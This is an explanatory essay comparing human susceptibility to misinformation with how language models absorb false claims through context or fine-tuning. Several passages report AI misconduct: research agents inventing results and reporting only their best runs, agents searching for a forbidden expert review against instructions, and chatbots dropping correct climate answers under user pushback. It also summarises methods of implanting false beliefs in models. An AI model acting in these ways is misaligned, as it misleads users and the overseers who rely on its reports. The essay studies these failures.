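Repetition makes a statement easier to process, and people tend to mistake this ease for a sign of truth. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. Fazio and colleagues showed in *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth* (2015) that it occurs even when people know better. Participants who had already read a false statement, such as one calling the short pleated skirt that Scots wear a "sari", rated it as more true than those who had not, even if a separate test showed that they knew the right answer (a kilt). Fazio and Sherry (2020) found the effect in children as young as five.

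Repetition usually shifts belief only a little, so people didn't necessarily believe the false statements outright. But the result is the opposite of what the HackerNoon essay predicts, because the participants had the knowledge to question the statement and apparently didn't use it. In later research, the effect was smaller in people who judged the accuracy of statements when they first read them. The children in Orticio and colleagues' study also had to judge each animal statement, which may have protected them in the same way.

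People often keep relying on false information even after it has been explicitly corrected, which is known as the continued influence effect. In an experiment by Johnson and Seifert (1994), people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned cans of oil paint and gas cylinders in a cupboard, and a later one said the cupboard had been empty. Many readers remembered the correction but still mentioned the paint or gas when explaining the thick smoke. The correction had removed the cause of the fire from their account without replacing it. When the reports also supplied another cause, such as evidence of arson, readers relied less on the false one.

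Researchers disagree about how well corrections work. In a 2023 meta-analysis, Chan and Albarracín found that attempts to correct falsehoods about science were, on average, unsuccessful. Butler and colleagues countered that such corrections are effective. *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (Chan and Albarracín, 2025) maintains that corrections tend to work less well in science than in other fields. The dispute is about average effects, and a clear correction that explains what really happened probably works better than a bare denial.

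### Guessing wrong before hearing the answer

People can remember an answer better if they first make an error and then learn what is right. Janet Metcalfe reviewed this research in *Learning from Errors* (2017). In one kind of experiment, participants see a word such as "whale" and guess which related word the researchers paired with it. They might guess "ocean" and then learn that the answer is "mammal". On a later test, they remember more of the right answers than people who saw both words together from the start. This can happen even when the second group studies the correct pair for as long as the first group spends guessing and seeing the answer.

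This is strictly a gain, because the comparison group had only correct information. One possible explanation is that trying to answer may bring related knowledge to mind, and the learner can then link the right answer to it. Consistent with this, Huelser and Metcalfe (2012) found that guessing helped with related pairs of words but not with unrelated ones. Their participants tended to think that the errors had harmed their learning even when the errors had helped.

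People are also especially likely to correct errors they were confident about, which is called the hypercorrection effect. Someone who is sure that Sydney is the capital of Australia will probably remember the correction to Canberra better than someone who is guessing. The surprise of being wrong seems to draw attention to the right answer.

The benefit depends on feedback, since without it people may remember their mistake. The errors are also the learner's own guesses, whereas the child in the essay accepts a false sum from her parents. And participants learn only the answer to one question. Learning that Canberra is the capital of Australia doesn't make anyone better at judging a claim about vaccines, which may be one reason feedback works so well for facts and so poorly for news headlines.

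### Bad first impressions

People can also form false beliefs without hearing a falsehood, because their choices determine what they experience. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (2001), Denrell and March called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove will never sit on a hot one again, or on a cold one either.

Suppose 100 people try a new restaurant where 70% of the meals are good. On the first visit, 30 of them have a bad meal and never return. The other 70 keep going and eventually learn the true rate. If the 30 who left believe that all the meals are bad, the group's average estimate is only 0.7 × 70% = 49%, even though nobody misremembered a meal or heard a false review.

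The bias runs in one direction because someone who overestimates the restaurant goes back and discovers the mistake, while someone who underestimates it stays away and never does. Denrell and March showed that this kind of learning biases learners against risky and unfamiliar options, even when those are as good as the alternatives. Unreported potholes had a similar effect on the city's model, but here the learners create the gap in the data themselves by staying away.

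Rich and Gureckis studied a more complicated version in *The Limits of Learning* (2018). They define a learning trap as a false belief that persists despite extensive experience. In their experiments, people decided whether to approach or avoid cartoon bees with several features. A bee was dangerous only if it had two particular features, but many people noticed just one of the two and avoided every bee that had it.

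If half of the bees have each feature, independently, then only a quarter are dangerous. A person who avoids every bee with the first feature avoids half of all bees, including a third of the harmless ones. The rule never leads to a sting, so nothing prompts the person to test it. People learned the full rule more often when they also saw what would have happened with the bees they avoided. Children may be less likely to get stuck in this way. Liquin and Gopnik (2022) found that children explored more than adults in a similar task and learned more as a result, even though they lost rewards by exploring.

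### Kind and wicked learning environments

The psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguished between kind and wicked learning environments in *Educating Intuition* (2001). In a kind environment, feedback is prompt and accurate, and the situations people learn from resemble those they will later face. In a wicked one, feedback is missing, delayed or misleading, so experience can make people more confident without making them more accurate.

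One of Hogarth's examples is a New York physician in the early twentieth century who was famous for recognising typhoid before any symptoms appeared. He examined patients by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands in between. Many of the patients he picked out did develop typhoid, probably because he had infected them. Each correct prediction strengthened his confidence, and more experience of the same kind could not have revealed the mistake.

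Orticio and colleagues' alien task was an unusually kind environment, because a single tap immediately gave a true answer. Self-diagnosis is often much closer to a wicked environment. Someone who decides that their tiredness means a thyroid problem might buy a supplement, feel better two weeks later because tiredness often passes anyway, and become surer of the diagnosis. A blood test could correct the belief, but someone who already feels better has little reason to take one.

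## Where does the comparison with human learners hold, and where does it fail?

People and language models recover from flawed data under similar conditions, but they take in false claims very differently. Someone who reads that tiredness means a thyroid problem can doubt it or ask a doctor. Training a model to write the same sentence makes the model more likely to produce it, whether or not it is true. A model given the sentence only in its context falls between these two cases.

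| | A person hears a false claim | A model reads it in context | Training uses it as a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check against existing knowledge | Possible, but people often skip it | Possible, but unreliable | None built in |
| Source of the claim | Known at first, often forgotten later | Still there in the text | Learned only if it helps predict the text |
| New evidence | The person can go and look | Only if the model has tools | Only if the developer adds it |
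| Reasons to resist | Reputation, interests, consequences | Habits from earlier training | None, apart from the other training data |
| Lasting effect | Depends on memory | None once the text is gone | Changed weights |

### Where the likeness holds

People and AI models both do better when something exposes the error. Children who recognised false statements about zebras checked more aliens afterwards, and people often remember an answer better if they first guess wrong and then hear the correction. Models trained on wrong steps followed by corrections solved more problems.

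The evidence that varied errors do less harm than consistent ones comes mostly from models. For people, the closest evidence is that a falsehood seems truer when they hear it again. Frequency therefore affects both people and models, but repetition usually shifts a person's belief only a little, whereas Krestnikov's models mostly favoured whichever consistent version was more common.

Both people and models can also become too sceptical. People who played the game Bad News believed fewer false tweets but also fewer true ones, and translation models that practised on false hints made less use of correct ones. But the models got better at telling correct hints from false ones. Independent trials of the game mostly did not find a similar improvement in people.

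Prior beliefs also affect reasoning in both people and language models. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) tested people and models such as GPT-3.5 on arguments like this one: "All flowers need water. Some things that need water are roses. So some flowers are roses." The conclusion is true but doesn't follow from the premises. Both people and models were more likely to call an argument valid if its conclusion was believable.

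The models resembled people less on a card puzzle. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with D on one side has 3 on the other. Testing the rule requires turning over D and 7, but many people choose D and 3. People and most of the models did better when the rule described a realistic situation, but the large models generally did better than the people and made different mistakes.

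### Reading a claim and being trained on it

Suppose a document says to bake cakes at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. If the document is in the context, the model conditions its answer on it but uses its existing weights. Those weights reflect the other recipes in its training data, so the model can give the usual temperature despite the document.

If a recipe is a training target, a training step changes the model's weights to make the recipe's text more probable, without comparing its temperature with those in other recipes. A person might doubt a claim because it is surprising, whereas a training step pushes the model harder towards a claim to which it assigns a low probability.

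*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compared the two routes using the cake claim and 23 other false claims. Llama 3.3 70B received each claim either in a persuasive instruction or through fine-tuning on thousands of invented documents. Both methods usually led the model to use the claim in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. When another model argued against the claim, the instructed model often dropped it, but the fine-tuned model usually kept it and sometimes argued back. Claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as a false law of gravity, were harder to instil.

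A model's caution about its context also depends on training. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, placed false facts in Qwen3-8B's instructions. When the original model went along with a false fact, it almost always named the instructions as its source. Versions trained to treat such facts as their own knowledge named the instructions less often. They also held to the facts more firmly when a user challenged them, though less firmly than models fine-tuned on documents about a single fact.

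Training can also leave a model unaffected by signs of reliability that a human reader would notice. Slocum and colleagues attributed the claims in their training documents to famous institutions, invented ones or none at all, and the attribution made no difference. The source did matter in the experiments in which models preferred newspapers to novels, because those sources disagreed and knowing the source helped predict which version would appear. Slocum and colleagues' documents all supported the same claim, so the source was little help in predicting the text.

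Telling a model directly that a claim is false may not stop it from learning the claim as true. *Negation Neglect* (Mayne, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning models on documents that flagged a claim as false made the models treat the claim as true. This happened in every model tested, including GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5, and with claims labelled as fiction. Mayne and colleagues argue that training favours solutions in which the claim is true. Models can learn the negation too, but further training tends to undo it. People have a milder version of this problem. Many readers of the warehouse fire reports still blamed the paint and gas cylinders after the correction, but they could remember that it had been made.

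A model fine-tuned on "Anna's teacher is Ben" may fail to say whom Ben teaches, although it could work this out if the sentence were in its prompt. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) found that models generally drew conclusions more flexibly from information in the prompt than from the same information in fine-tuning data. Adding the conclusions drawn in context to the fine-tuning data reduced the gap. This method resembles what the child in the HackerNoon essay does when working out what would follow if 2 + 2 were 5. It would presumably also teach a model the consequences of a false claim, unless something checked them.

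Training a model to accept a false claim can also take far more text than a person needs. Slocum and colleagues typically needed 2,000 to 10,000 documents to instil one, or about one to five million tokens. A person would need roughly 50 to 250 hours to read that much, yet people can pick up a false belief from one conversation. A model can also use a claim immediately when it reads it in context, but it loses the claim once the text is removed from that context.

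### People and models on the same tasks

Qiu and colleagues also asked people to recommend flights to simulated users. The table shows how often each recommended the right flight out of three.

| | After one round | After five rounds | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% | 0 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% | 2 points |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% | 6 points |
| People | 39% | 47% | 8 points |
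| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% | 13 points |
| Bayesian assistant | 58% | 81% | 23 points |

People learned more from the users' choices than most of the untrained models did, but less than Llama 3 70B. The comparison is rough because the people saw only 48 of the 624 users, and all these models are now old. After being trained to copy the Bayesian assistant, the three smaller models reached 68% to 76%, far above the human result. They needed thousands of example conversations, whereas the people improved within five rounds.

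GPT-5 was also more consistent than people in a test of probability judgements. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) used answers from 553 Americans who had estimated the candidates' chances in several states shortly before the 2020 presidential election. They ran GPT-5 once for each person, giving it the same questions and a matching age, gender, education and home state.

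GPT-5 broke basic rules of probability less often than people did when judging election chances. One rule is that Biden can't be more likely to win both Ohio and Missouri than to win Ohio. People broke it in 58.5% of such judgements and GPT-5 in 18.8%. Another is that he can't be less likely to win at least one of the two states than to win Ohio. People broke that rule in 57.5% of such judgements and GPT-5 in 18.7%. The two candidates' chances in one state should also add up to 100%. People's estimates missed this total by 25 percentage points on average, while GPT-5's almost never missed it.

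The test measured whether the probabilities were consistent with each other, not whether they were accurate or changed correctly with new evidence. GPT-5 may also have had information about who won, although its instructions were to answer as if it didn't. Imannezhad and colleagues showed it only its last seven answers to imitate human memory, but nobody knows how close the imitation is.

### Evidence that contradicts expectations

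People sometimes resist evidence because they dislike where it leads. Stewart-Williams's *Cognitive Chicanery* describes five experiments by Clark and colleagues, with 7,040 participants, in which people dismissed unwelcome scientific claims by, for example, calling them incomprehensible or making criticisms that contradicted each other. A model has no career or friendships at risk, but what it learned in training can still weaken the effect of new evidence.

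In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) tested this with newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They gave AI agents that can write and run code 18 biology questions and the data needed to answer them. They then altered the data to remove the evidence for the right answer or to support a different one.

The Claude agents answered 95% of the questions correctly with the original data and 83% with no data. When the evidence was reversed, they followed it in only 61% of runs. In just 41% of runs, they gave the correct answer with the original data, reacted when the evidence disappeared and followed it when it was reversed. In one run, the agent noticed that a gene was missing from the data but chose it anyway as "the only option left".

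The agents could often analyse the data but didn't follow the result. When Zhang and Li replaced gene names with meaningless codes in ten of the tasks, the agents followed reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58%. A biologist might also distrust a file that contradicts well-known biology, sometimes rightly. But in most runs where the agents kept the old answer, they never mentioned a conflict, so this doesn't look like reasoned distrust.

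Chatbots can have the opposite problem with users. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* describes a University College London study for UNESCO, presented in November 2026. Models answered about 90% of simple climate questions correctly, but accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points when users repeatedly disagreed. The researchers partly blame training that rewards agreeable answers. TechCentral.ie's *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged* reports that some of the challenges used plausible but invented claims, so the models may have been responding to apparent evidence as well as to disagreement. Even the best models correctly judged whether new evidence supported or contradicted established findings only 71% to 77% of the time.

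### Can agents go and look?

Agents can search the web and run experiments, which gives them something like the child's ability to remove an alien's glasses, but they don't always use it well. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks such as identifying unknown chemicals, and analysed a sample of their written reasoning. In 68% of these records, the agent obtained a result and carried on without using it. In 71% it never revised a belief, and in just 26% it revised one because evidence had refuted it.

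Some of this may be harmless, since an agent following a fixed procedure may have nothing to revise. But even in tasks that required testing hypotheses, agents ignored results in 60% of the records. The three models were older, and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Zhang and Li's results suggest that newer agents still have related problems, though the tests are too different to show a trend. Neither study measured how often human scientists do the same.

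An agent can also search for an answer instead of weighing the evidence. *AI Is Already Giving Medical Conclusions. Are They Any Good?* (Jung, 2026) describes a test in which agents had to draw medical conclusions from studies on the web. Some looked for the published expert review that contained the answer, despite instructions not to. Finding that review doesn't show that an agent could have judged the studies itself, even though the review might serve a patient well.

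Records make an agent's reasoning easier to check. The agent in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) links every change of belief to a specific piece of evidence. Its records show that every hypothesis it initially gave a probability above 0.7 was eventually marked as supported. The initial estimates may have been good, or the agent may have tended to stick with ideas it already favoured. Telling which would require an outside check on the hypotheses.

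A record also has to include the failures. NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers* reports that Nihar Shah and colleagues caught two research agents inventing results and reporting only the best of several runs. Human scientists do this too, but peer review and replication can expose it, and the risk to their reputation discourages it. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) adds that people don't naturally ask what the evidence would look like if they were wrong, and scientists learn to do so through training. The fairest human comparison for these agents is therefore a trained scientist with critical colleagues, a much higher standard than a person working alone.

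### Does the inoculation metaphor fit?

A vaccine exposes the body to a weakened or harmless form of a threat, and the immune system learns to respond to the real one. The table shows what corresponds to each part of this process when people or models learn from flawed material.

| | Weakened dose | Immune response |
|---|---|---|
| Inoculating people against misinformation | A weak argument with a refutation, or examples of manipulation with an explanation | Counterarguments or recognition of the technique, though perhaps only general doubt |
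| Training a model on misleading inputs | An error in the input, with the correct answer as the target | A learned tendency to resist similar errors |
| Inoculation prompting | None, since the bad examples keep their full strength | None, since the instruction makes the model learn less from them |
| Toxic text in pretraining | None, since the posts keep their full strength | None until developers use the model's clearer representation of toxicity to suppress it |
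| Training on false text alone | None | None |

The comparison with human learners holds best when a model practises on misleading inputs, because it learns a response that it can use against similar errors later. The model can also overreact by rejecting good information.

Inoculation prompting works almost in the opposite way to vaccination. A vaccinated person is better prepared to meet the same germ again, but an inoculated model may misbehave when it meets an instruction like the one from its training. The method limits what the model picks up from flawed data during training, but builds no defence for later.

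The closest equivalent of psychological inoculation would be to train a model on false claims with refutations attached. Mayne and colleagues' results suggest that this can teach the model the claims it is supposed to protect against. A refutation weakens a claim's effect on human readers because they can use it to reject the claim, but a training step can strengthen the claim in the model without retaining the refutation.
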